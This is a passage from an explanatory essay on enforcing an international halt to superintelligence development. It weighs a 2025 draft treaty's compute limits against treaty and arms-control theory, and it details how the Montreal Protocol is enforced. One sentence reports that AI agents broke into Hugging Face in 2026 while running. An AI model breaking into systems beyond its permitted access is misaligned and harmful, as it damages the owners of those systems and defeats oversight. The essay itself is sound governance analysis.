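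Barnett also thinks that only something like a police state could sustain a ban indefinitely. Heninger reports that Barnett accepts that ordinary regulation might pause AI research for 50 years, but thinks a pause of 1,000 years would need something more dramatic. Barnett's own essay gives a shorter figure for ordinary regulation, a few decades. Heninger doubts that a police state would last 1,000 years either. Any institution has to persuade each new generation, or at least its elite, that it is worth keeping, and he expects one that relies less on force and more on public belief to last longer. The practical disagreement is about the next few decades.

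### The 2025 draft agreement

Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, have written the most detailed proposal for a halt, although they describe many of its numbers as guesses. The United States and China would lead it and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. The drafters expect nearly all other countries to join, some because they fear superintelligence and others to get access to chips or avoid sanctions. A technical body would run the inspections and propose changes to the limits.

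They accept that governments are not ready for this and suggest six stages, beginning with joint declarations. The alert channel that Bessent described in November 2026 resembles a measure in their second stage. The ban would take effect in the fourth.

| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |
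| Any other training | Above 10^22 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it |
| Any other training | Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Keeping AI chips together or linked | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Owners must register them and keep them at a monitored site |

The technical body could allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, but the upper limit is well under a hundredth of the compute used in the largest known training runs. Scher and colleagues describe it as slightly below what developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, but their example, DeepSeek's V3, took about three times as much. They set the limit low because better algorithms produce more capable models with the same compute. By their count, 50 to 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these, so the agreement would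 restrict only further training and let people keep using them.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. The drafters calculate that 16 of them would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. These figures are correct if the chips run at half their top speed in a low-precision format, together performing about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. An owner of 16 chips could therefore pass the lower limit in a week without having to register them, and inspectors would mostly have to trust that owner to report the run.

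Countries would have 120 days to find all larger clusters and bring them into monitored sites. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. The biggest data centres could stay where they are, while clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips would generally have to move. Anyone moving chips later would have to give 14 days' notice. Officials would use inspectors, cameras and power measurements to check what the chips were doing, and if they still could not tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

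The deadlines in the proposal conflict. The agreement's text allows 120 days for every covered cluster, but an appendix on finding chips allows two years for clusters of up to 100 chips. At the speed the drafters assume, a hidden cluster of 99 chips could do 10^24 FLOP of training in about 118 days, so it could finish six such runs before the later deadline.

The agreement would also restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many sites and on better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Scher and colleagues say they dislike this part but consider it necessary, citing an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. Each country would have an agency to keep in touch with researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people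 who used to do the restricted research, monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, in the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, goes further. It would let officials monitor researchers' "whereabouts" as well as their jobs, and would restrict research into any kind of AI other than machine learning. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft, Scher (2025) called checking compliance with the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

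Countries outside the agreement would normally get no AI chips and no equipment for making them. They would also need the technical body's permission to import other advanced chips, which include the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. A country that tried to build superintelligence could face sanctions, then sabotage, and as a last resort military strikes on its hardware. Members would promise not to retaliate for such strikes. The drafters cite the Israeli and US attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. Those attacks show that states are willing to use force in this way, but not that it leads to a lasting ban.

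A country could leave the agreement after 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, which is far more than treaties usually demand. Scher and colleagues point out that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons.

### How narrow the draft is

Under the agreement, most people in member countries could keep using existing chatbots, and nobody would inspect their computers. Heavy monitoring would be limited to large data centres and the few factories that make advanced AI chips.

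The number of parties to watch grows quickly as the regulated clusters and training runs get smaller. Yudkowsky and Soares's case for a non-invasive ban rests on training runs that use 100,000 chips, but both versions of the agreement cover clusters of 17 chips, nearly 6,000 times smaller. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^22 FLOP would cost about $5,600 at the speed the drafters assume, or about $17,000 at the efficiency DeepSeek reported for V3. A university laboratory can afford that, but it would have to hand over its code, give officials access to its data and wait for one American and one Chinese inspector to approve the run in person.

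Scher and colleagues give no estimate of staff or cost. If 300 monitored sites each had one American and one Chinese inspector on duty day and night, the sites alone would need 3,000 inspectors, since it takes about five people to fill each post. Cameras could replace many of them, while more sites would require more inspectors. An inspectorate of this size would be a large new agency but not an unusual one. The United States already employs several thousand meat inspectors, and slaughterhouses cannot operate without them.

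The agreement intrudes most on private life where it deals with researchers. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. A state could easily keep track of where 5,000 people work, but it would still be monitoring people as well as sites, and officials would have to decide how far to extend the monitoring beyond the leading companies.

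The agreement Scher and colleagues drafted would also grant broad legal powers. Police could run sting operations against chip smugglers, and a country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected secret site within 24 hours. But these surprise inspections need the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. This makes the agreement much tougher on weaker states than on the two with the most AI. The supplement's version removes the veto by having a 15-member council decide by majority, but the two countries might be less willing to accept that.

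They acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, and suggest limiting what officials may do, sharing control internationally and being open about how the powers are used. Their main reply is that the alternative is worse, because without an agreement, one to ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence (one that does what they want). This answers Belrose only for readers who think superintelligence is likely soon, since anyone who doubts that would be weighing the powers of a real inspectorate against a speculative risk of dictatorship.

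The agreement has no end date, and its drafters think the halt might have to last for decades. How narrow its controls could stay also depends on when it starts. In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were too weak for ordinary use to speed up the development of superintelligence much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. They warn that once a model could cause catastrophic harm simply by running, governments would have to control its use as well, with more invasive measures. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did so while running, so a rule against large training runs would not have stopped them once their model existed. Catching a similar break-in could require inspectors to look at what people ask models to do, which is much closer to the surveillance that Barnett fears.

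## The case that incentives and the technology itself decide how much enforcement is needed

Barnett expects a lasting ban on AI to need a police state, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect a temporary one to need little beyond control of chips and research. On a third view, governments have less choice than either side implies, because the number of officials a ban needs depends on how many people would gain by breaking it and how easily others could detect them. This view draws on research into environmental treaties and arms control, most of which isn't about AI.

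### Treaties that enforce themselves

In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), the economist Scott Barrett argues that a treaty has to be self-enforcing because no authority stands above states and members can usually leave after giving notice. In a self-enforcing treaty, each member does better by staying in and complying than by leaving or cheating.

The prisoner's dilemma shows why it is difficult to get countries to stop making a harmful product, even when they would all gain if they all stopped. In an example with invented numbers, ten countries must each decide whether to stop. A country that stops loses 5 points but gives every country, including itself, 1 point. Stopping therefore leaves it 4 points worse off however many others have stopped, so every country carries on. If all ten stopped, each would receive 10 points and lose 5, ending up 5 points better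 off than if none had.

The ten countries could sign a treaty and threaten to abandon it if anyone left. But if one did leave, the remaining nine would each be 4 better off keeping the treaty, so they would probably keep it. The country that left would then still receive 9 from their efforts while contributing nothing. Barrett argues that this problem is common because punishing a deserter usually hurts the punishers too, and the threat doesn't deter anyone if nobody believes it.

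Trade penalties can change the result. Suppose that outsiders lose 0.6 in trade for each member of the treaty.

| Other countries that have joined | Payoff from staying out | Payoff from joining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 |
| 3 | 1.2 | −1 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 9 | 3.6 | 5 |

If members threaten to restrict trade with non-members, a country gains by joining once seven others have joined. Eight countries must still join together, which they could do by agreeing that the treaty takes effect only when eight have ratified it. The ozone treaty used this kind of threat, and customs officers can carry it out without inspecting anyone's factories.

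Barrett adds that a penalty big enough to stop a country from leaving will also stop it from cheating, because a member can't gain more by cheating than by ignoring the treaty altogether. That is true only if the other members notice the cheating.

A credible threat may never have to be carried out. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, gives the example of the US steel tariffs of 2002. The World Trade Organization ruled against them, and the European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus fruit, which would start less than a year before a US presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin.

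The same article argues that a climate treaty must get countries to join, get them to comply, and require large cuts in emissions, all at once. Nearly every country joined the UN's 1992 climate convention and complied with it perfectly, but it required no cuts. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to cut emissions by about 5 percent on average. The United States never ratified it. Canada did, but its emissions in 2005 were about 30 percent above its target.

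Barrett found that cooperation is often hardest where it would do the most good. If every cost and benefit in the game were ten times as large but the trade penalty stayed the same, full cooperation would leave each country 50 better off. But a country could gain a net 40 by leaving and would lose at most 5.4 in trade, so the treaty would collapse. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) also found that such treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

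For AI, only a few countries may matter, but the stakes could be enormous. Trade penalties will hardly deter a government that believes Barnett's forecast that one defector could become richer than the rest of the world combined. But if a government agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligence would kill everyone, including its builders, it has nothing to gain by defecting. How much enforcement is needed therefore depends partly on what governments believe, and persuading them could reduce the number of inspectors needed.

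### Inspections that reveal too much

Rival states seldom agree to disarm and let inspectors check, even though inspectors are cheap compared with weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is because inspections can reveal too much. Inspections have to show that a state is complying without giving its rival so much information that the rival would rather use it against that state than keep the agreement, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

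Their model shows how temptation raises the amount of monitoring needed. In each period, a state that cheats pays a cost k and has a probability λ of obtaining the weapon. If it fails, the other side detects the attempt with probability τ. The weapon would gain it G, and S is the most that the other side can offer as a reward for compliance. The cheat loses that reward if the other side catches it, or if it succeeds, since everyone then learns of the weapon. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the state complies if:

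[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

With invented values of S = 10, k = 1 and G = 60, monitors must detect at least 44 percent of failed attempts if the chance of success is 10 percent, and at least 76 percent if it is 15 percent. A weapon that a state can build quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring, and so does one that would greatly change the balance of power.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Iraq suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, who needed to see places including Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the security service that protected him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was backing attempts to overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons,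 and the United States invaded in 2003.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship takes years to build and spies could easily find one under construction. They did not agree on limits for aircraft. Factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers, so each side would have needed inspectors in the other's factories. Britain objected to inspections partly because they would have revealed how small its military stocks were, which might have destroyed France's confidence in Britain's promise to defend it.

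In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of missile sites, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles became possible after American negotiators proposed closely inspecting only one production plant. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type, without revealing the design of the others. Better inspection methods clearly helped, but Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals opposed inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the new willingness to accept inspections came from the sensor.

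On this theory, money is rarely the main obstacle to verification. Coe and Vaynman treat inspectors' budgets as negligible compared with the cost of weapons and war. A larger inspectorate does not help if the state under inspection refuses to let inspectors in.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, doubts that good monitoring would be enough. It argues that the United States usually avoids acting on rivals' violations because it wants to protect the agreement, and that hostile states will not limit weapons they consider critical to their goals. The interwar naval treaties are a partial counterexample. They restrained the building of large warships, which mattered greatly to the signatories, for over a decade before Japan and Germany abandoned the limits.

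### When military and civilian uses look alike

In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examined why some technologies are easier to control than others. Nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so they ask how easily an outsider can tell the military use from the civilian one, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and a close look exposes many unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used. Control should therefore be hardest when both are true.

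They tested this on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some technologies changed over time and count as more than one case, so there are 29 cases in total.

| | Few uses | Widespread uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | 2 cases: early satellites, and long-range rockets after 1970. Both came under agreements. | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and artillery. Many came under limits, checked by intelligence services or restricted inspections. |
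| Military use hard to recognise | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Some came under agreements, with intrusive inspections or a narrow scope. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, and space technology after 1970. The only agreement was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. |

Nuclear technology shows why the second property matters. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. Governments accepted inspections partly because a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of their armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors might steal industrial secrets, but did not mention any wider military risk.

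Talks on anti-satellite weapons went worse. In the late 1970s Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans refused but could not find a way to prove the Shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections thorough enough to verify a ban could expose unacceptable amounts of sensitive information.

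Vaynman's two studies give different explanations for why the superpowers failed to freeze their long-range missiles in 1964 but agreed on limits in the 1970s. Vaynman and Coe credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to changes in the rockets, since the military ones moved into underground silos while the civilian ones grew larger and stayed on open launch pads. The satellites and the rockets changed over the same few years, so their effects cannot be separated in this case. The difference matters because governments can pay for better satellites but have much less control over whether military and civilian designs diverge.

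Vaynman and Volpe predict that military AI will belong to the hardest group, because the differences between military and civilian systems are in code that states will not want to show each other. They suggest rules on how states use AI instead of what AI they possess, though other governments could then respond only after the damage was done. Their prediction goes beyond the evidence they tested, because they left out technologies that only support or improve weapons, and much of AI fits that description.

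If a moratorium covered all uses, inspectors would not have to tell military from civilian work. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could in principle have banned all motor vehicles, which would have been easier to check than a ban on military ones but very costly to the civilian economy. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues similarly forbids most large training runs, whatever their purpose. This makes violations easier to recognise but gives more people a reason to commit them.

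Inspectors might also be able to check hardware without reading code. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concludes that physical assets are much easier to govern than information.

### What the historical record leaves out

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, has collected dozens of possible cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a technology. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on weapons that would scatter radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

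Maas thinks people underestimate how often technologies go unbuilt, because a technology that nobody built is easy to forget. People may also assume afterwards that it would never have worked, even when fear of the risks or a quarrel between officials stopped it. But he accepts that some decision-makers did think the technology unworkable, too expensive or unnecessary. We can learn little about enforcement from such cases. For example, cost and safety concerns ended the plans for nuclear-powered aircraft, so no government needed inspectors to look for secret ones.

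Maas himself doubts that AI resembles the easiest cases. Several of the abandoned technologies would have taken many years to develop before earning anything, and a single institution often controlled the work. By contrast, many competing companies develop AI, and they sell each new model. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute.

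The record of treaties has a similar selection problem. Barrett raises the possibility that countries comply so well because they sign only what they would have done anyway. Suppose governments considered banning 100 technologies and banned only the 20 for which a small office could enforce the ban. Anyone who studied those 20 would conclude that bans are easy to enforce, and would learn nothing about the other 80. In practice the selection is less complete, since governments also ban some things that millions of people want, such as heroin and cocaine.

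The ozone treaty is the usual example of success, and *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out that reasonable substitutes were available and most countries expected to gain more than they spent. But a ban can also help create such favourable circumstances, so low demand for a banned product may be partly a result of the ban. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, the ozone treaty assured chemical companies of a growing market for replacements, which encouraged them to innovate.

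Researchers' choice of which technologies to compare is another source of selection bias. Vermeer picked his four technologies mainly because influential people had already proposed them as models for governing AI. That is a sensible way to examine those proposals, but it can't show how often control succeeds. Vaynman and Volpe avoid much of this problem by including every technology that meets their definition, whether or not states agreed to limit it.

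A fair comparison of enforcement costs would start with proposed bans, including those that governments rejected or later dropped. It would record whether each technology worked, how many people could make it, and how much they stood to gain when the ban began. Researchers could then compare equally tempting technologies that differed in how easy they were to detect, and follow a single technology before and after a good substitute appeared. They would also have to record how hard officials looked for violations, because violations of a ban that nobody checks can go unrecorded.

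## How the ban on ozone-depleting substances is enforced

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty that limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam because they do not burn and are not very poisonous. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs last long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring.

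Every country has since joined the treaty. In November 2026 the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's UN office in Nairobi, said that members had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. That figure is based on what governments report and leaves out chemicals that factories use up in making other products.

### What the treaty restricts

The treaty limits how much of each substance a country may produce and consume. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so a country that makes 1,000 tonnes, imports 200 and exports 500 has consumed 700. Officials can calculate this from factory and customs records without tracking who owns refrigerators, and owners may keep old ones until they break. Some governments also regulate repair shops. In the United States, mechanics who service car air conditioners need a certificate and must capture the gas instead of releasing it.

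Officials weight each tonne of a substance by the damage it does to the ozone layer compared with a tonne of CFC-11. HCFC-22, a common refrigerant, does about 5.5 percent as much damage, so 18 tonnes of it count as roughly one ozone-depleting potential tonne, or "ODP-tonne".

The first version of the treaty was much weaker than a ban. It covered five CFCs and three halons, which are gases used to put out fires, and required industrialised countries only to halve their CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Governments tightened it several times as scientists found more serious damage to the ozone layer and substitutes improved.

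| Substance | Main uses | Deadline for industrialised countries | Deadline for developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Refrigerants, foam, sprays | 1996 | 2010 |
| Halons | Fire extinguishers | 1994 | 2010 |
| HCFCs, less harmful stand-ins for CFCs | Refrigerants, foam | 2020 | 2030 |
| HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate | Refrigerants | 85 percent cut by 2036 | 80 percent cut by 2045, or 85 percent by 2047 |

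The Kigali Amendment of 2016 set the HFC limits, which start later for some countries. Governments can also get exemptions, for example to repair existing equipment with small amounts of HCFCs after the deadline.

### Reports, licences and trade limits

Each government must report by 30 September how much it produced, imported, exported and destroyed in the previous year. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025) records that 170 of the 198 parties met the deadline for their 2024 figures, and that 194 had reported a month later. The other four (Armenia, the Comoros, Iceland, and Sao Tome and Principe) were in breach only because their reports were late.

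The Secretariat checks each figure against the country's limit, but it does not audit factories. Even honest reports can contain large errors. In 2025 the parties let eleven countries correct old figures, and Nigeria's reported HFC consumption for 2020 rose from 2.6 million to 13.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The corrections raised Nigeria's average for 2020 to 2022 from about 9.5 million to 19.3 million tonnes. That average helps set its future limits, so a government can benefit from revising its past consumption upward. The parties require evidence for such changes, and some corrections go against the country's interest. Brazil, for example, asked to lower its figure for 2022 by over 10 percent.

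Countries use licences to keep shipments within their national totals. An importer applies to the national ozone office, the office subtracts the shipment from the country's quota for the year, and customs officers compare the licence with what arrives. Before a shipment leaves, officials in the exporting country can also ask the importing country's office whether it approved the shipment. By November 2025, 162 of the 169 parties to the Kigali Amendment had reported running such a system for HFCs.

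In their 2025 decision, the parties credited licensing with much of the treaty's success. These governments were judging their own work, and they did not try to separate the effect of licences from that of cheaper substitutes.

The treaty also forbids members to trade in controlled substances with non-members, which gave other countries a reason to join, as Barrett's theory predicts. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992. Every country is now a member, so there are no outsiders left to exclude from trade in CFCs. A similar ban on trade in HFCs with countries that have not accepted the Kigali Amendment takes effect in 2033.

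### When a country breaks the rules

The Implementation Committee, made up of ten governments, reviews breaches and recommends a response, and all the parties then decide. They usually start with help, such as money and advice. If that fails, they issue a warning, and after that they can suspend the country's right to trade in the substance. In November 2025 the parties adopted all nine decisions that the committee proposed, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), which reports on UN environmental talks. Four of those decisions show how differently the parties treat offenders.

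| Country | Substance and year | Limit on consumption | Reported consumption | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | HCFCs, 2023 | 33.2 ODP-tonnes | 57.8 ODP-tonnes | All HCFC trade suspended |
| Mali | HFCs, 2024 | 399,935 tonnes of CO2 equivalent | 1,773,126 | Request for a plan or corrected figures |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | HFCs, 2024 | 25,280 tonnes of CO2 equivalent | 45,975 | Warning and request for a revised plan |
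| Tajikistan | HFCs, 2023 | 424,270 tonnes of CO2 equivalent | 457,613 | Request for a plan |

Mali consumed more than four times its limit and still kept its international aid, on condition that it sent the missing information. Mali thinks its old figures are wrong. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines proposed to take until 2035 to get back under its limit. The parties assume that small, poor countries break the rules because their administration is weak, and that cutting off aid would make it weaker. That seems reasonable for a country like Saint Vincent, with about 100,000 people, but it would be dangerous to assume the same of a state that wanted to cheat.

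North Korea is the harder case. It exceeded its HCFC limits in 2019 and promised to stop production by 2023, but it reported making 24.8 ODP-tonnes that year. It ignored repeated requests for an explanation, and the other parties suspended its HCFC trade six years after the first breach. In 2024 it consumed 51.4 ODP-tonnes and produced 21.6, so imports supplied about 58 percent of its consumption. The suspension could cut off those imports but cannot close North Korea's own factory. The parties knew about the breach only because North Korea had reported it.

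Enforcement faced a bigger test in 1995, when Russia said that it could not stop making CFCs by the 1996 deadline. The other parties restricted its exports, and donor countries then helped pay to close the factories. Russian production ended in 2000, nearly five years late.

### What enforcement costs

In 1987 about twenty chemical companies made nearly all the CFCs produced outside the communist countries. Five of them were American, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply. Counting these companies' output was easy. Thousands more firms bought CFCs to make refrigerators, foam or electronics, but governments could regulate them through their suppliers.

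| Body | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone Secretariat | 17 posts | $5.9 million for 2026 |
| Implementation Committee | Delegates from ten governments | About $230,000 a year for meetings and travel |
| Ozone office in a small developing country | Typically one to three people | At least $60,000 a year from the Multilateral Fund |
| Multilateral Fund | About 30 people in its own secretariat | $695 million for 2027–2029 |

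The Ozone Secretariat's *Proposed budgets for 2026 and 2027 of the Trust Fund* (2025) lists a single officer for monitoring and compliance. One senior official had been doing nearly all of the scientific work. Almost half of the Secretariat's proposed flat budget for 2026 would go to meetings and to travel for delegates and experts.

National ozone offices employ more people in total. If each of the 198 parties had three full-time ozone officials, there would be about 600 worldwide, roughly a fifth of the staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. This estimate excludes customs officers, who check refrigerants among other goods, and the larger environment ministries of countries such as China.

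Most of the money spent on enforcing the ban pays for helping countries comply rather than for catching violators. Since 1991 industrialised countries have paid into the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries buy new factory equipment, close old plants and train technicians and customs officers. These contributions had reached over $3 billion by 2014, according to a UNEP report on that year's meeting of the parties. Budgets for 2015 to 2026 add about $2.5 billion, but this includes money carried over from one period to the next, so the total is probably around $5 billion.

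The budget for 2024 to 2026 was a record $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). For 2027 to 2029, the treaty's technical panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, which is 41 to 57 percent of the estimated need. Only $360 million is new money, and the rest is left over from earlier budgets. In 2025 the United States had complained that the 2024 to 2026 budget was too high, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group.

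Even the Fund's reduced budget is about $230 million a year, nearly 40 times what the Secretariat costs. Without the Fund, many poorer countries would have had little reason to join the ban. India and China stayed out until governments created it in 1990.

### Smuggling in the 1990s

The United States stopped making CFCs for ordinary domestic use at the end of 1995, when tens of millions of American cars still had air conditioners that needed CFC-12. Converting an older car to the substitute could cost several hundred dollars. Legal stocks were expensive, partly because of a federal tax of $5.35 a pound in 1995, so a smuggler who avoided the tax saved about $11,800 a tonne. Smugglers had plentiful supplies abroad, since developing countries could legally make CFCs until 2010 and Russia was still making them after its deadline to stop.

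Estimates of the worldwide illegal trade in CFCs in the mid-1990s range from 16,000 to 38,000 tonnes a year, or about 1.5 to 3.5 percent of world consumption before the treaty. Officials in Miami ranked CFCs second to illegal drugs among smuggled goods by value. Many smugglers labelled new CFCs as recycled, because the treaty allows trade in recycled material and the two are hard to tell apart in a laboratory. Others declared that their cargo was only passing through the United States, then sold it there.

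American customs officers, tax investigators, environmental officials and prosecutors responded to CFC smuggling with Operation Cool Breeze, a joint operation in Miami. They seized hundreds of tonnes of CFCs, and courts sent some of the smugglers to prison. The US Environmental Protection Agency also began to require importers of used CFCs to show which equipment the gas had come from, so that its staff could check this information before the cargo arrived. In 1997, ten years after the Montreal Protocol was signed, the parties made import and export licences compulsory for every member.

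The investigators worked mostly at ports and warehouses, under existing customs and tax laws. American carmakers had switched their new models to HFC-134a by 1994, so demand for CFC-12 fell each year as drivers scrapped the older cars that needed it, and the police never had to search garages for old air conditioners.

### The secret CFC-11 factories

Governments had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2006. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions had risen. They estimated that average emissions in 2014 to 2016 were about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent, above the average for 2002 to 2012. Old foam and refrigerators leak CFC-11, but they leak less as the CFC-11 in them runs out, so a sustained rise pointed to new production.

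The scientists could estimate emissions because CFC-11 disappears from the atmosphere slowly and at a fairly well-known rate. If B is the amount in the atmosphere, ΔB is its change over a year and τ is the average lifetime of the gas in years, then the year's emissions E are:

E = ΔB + B/τ

Suppose the atmosphere holds roughly 5.5 million tonnes of CFC-11, with an average lifetime of 55 years. About 100,000 tonnes then break down each year. If the total falls by only 45,000 tonnes in a year, emissions must have been 55,000 tonnes. If it later falls by only 32,000 tonnes a year, emissions must have risen to 68,000. Scientists do not know the lifetime exactly, but a lifetime of 50 years would add about 10,000 tonnes to both estimates and leave the increase of 13,000 tonnes unchanged. The scientists also had to rule out changes in the winds that carry CFC-11 to the upper atmosphere, which can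 look like changes in emissions.

To find where CFC-11 is coming from, scientists need frequent measurements close to the source, because the worldwide total does not show its origin. Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues used air-monitoring stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. When the concentration of CFC-11 jumped, they used weather records to calculate where that air had been over the previous days. In May 2019 they reported that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, with the increase mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. Scientists could not trace the rest because few stations were close enough to possible sources elsewhere.

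Interviews provided information that air samples could not. In 2018 campaigners found 18 Chinese foam companies, in ten provinces, that admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives and worked well.

China's environment ministry inspected more than a thousand firms that year and shut some illegal production sites. It reported finding CFC-11 at only about ten of the firms, far less than the emissions implied. Officials also tightened their supervision of plants that produce carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. Making a tonne of CFC-11 takes at least 1.1 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, so controlling these plants can limit CFC-11 production. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province fined a company that had bought hundreds of tonnes of CFC-11, and sentenced its owner to ten months in prison.

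Two studies in *Nature* in February 2021 reported that annual global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to around 52,000 tonnes, and that eastern China's fell to about 5,000 tonnes, roughly their level before the rise. The timing suggests that the publicity and the crackdown worked, although nobody outside China can say which measures mattered most. Much of the illegal CFC-11 is still in foam in the walls of buildings and will leak out over decades.

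Unlike ordinary inspections, the air sampling on Jeju and Hateruma exposed undeclared production and did not require China's permission to enter. Like the search for nuclear test debris, the method works only for activities that release a distinctive substance. It detects the release, which may come long after the production, and cannot identify a particular factory, so Chinese officials still had to find and close the plants. About six years passed between the start of the rise in emissions and its reversal.

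### Leaks the treaty has not closed

Air sampling has also revealed a problem that governments have been slower to fix. HFC-23 is a very strong greenhouse gas that forms as a waste product when factories make HCFC-22. It does not harm the ozone layer, but the Kigali Amendment covers it. Kieran Stanley and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the world released about 15,900 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2018, while countries' reports implied only about 2,400. The difference warms the climate about as much as 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

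The amendment requires factories to destroy HFC-23 "to the extent practicable", which is loose enough that it could excuse many failures to do so. Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* reports that a newer study and the treaty's own scientific panel reached similar estimates. David Fahey, a co-chair of the panel, said the science was "pretty clear" and that delegates had to decide whether the problem was important enough to act on. In 2025 delegates invited countries that make HCFC-22 to explain how they estimate their emissions, and in 2026 they encouraged countries to share measurements, but both steps are voluntary.

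The treaty also leaves a legal gap by exempting ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstock, the raw material for other products such as non-stick plastics. Negotiators expected little of it to escape. The *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) warned that feedstock use and emissions were growing rapidly, and calculated that ending those emissions could bring forward the recovery of the ozone layer outside the polar regions by almost four years. A newer study estimates a longer delay of about seven years, according to Scientific Frontline's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* (2026). The parties discussed feedstock in November 2025 but could not agree on what to do. The core report of the next four-yearly assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's web page for the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*.

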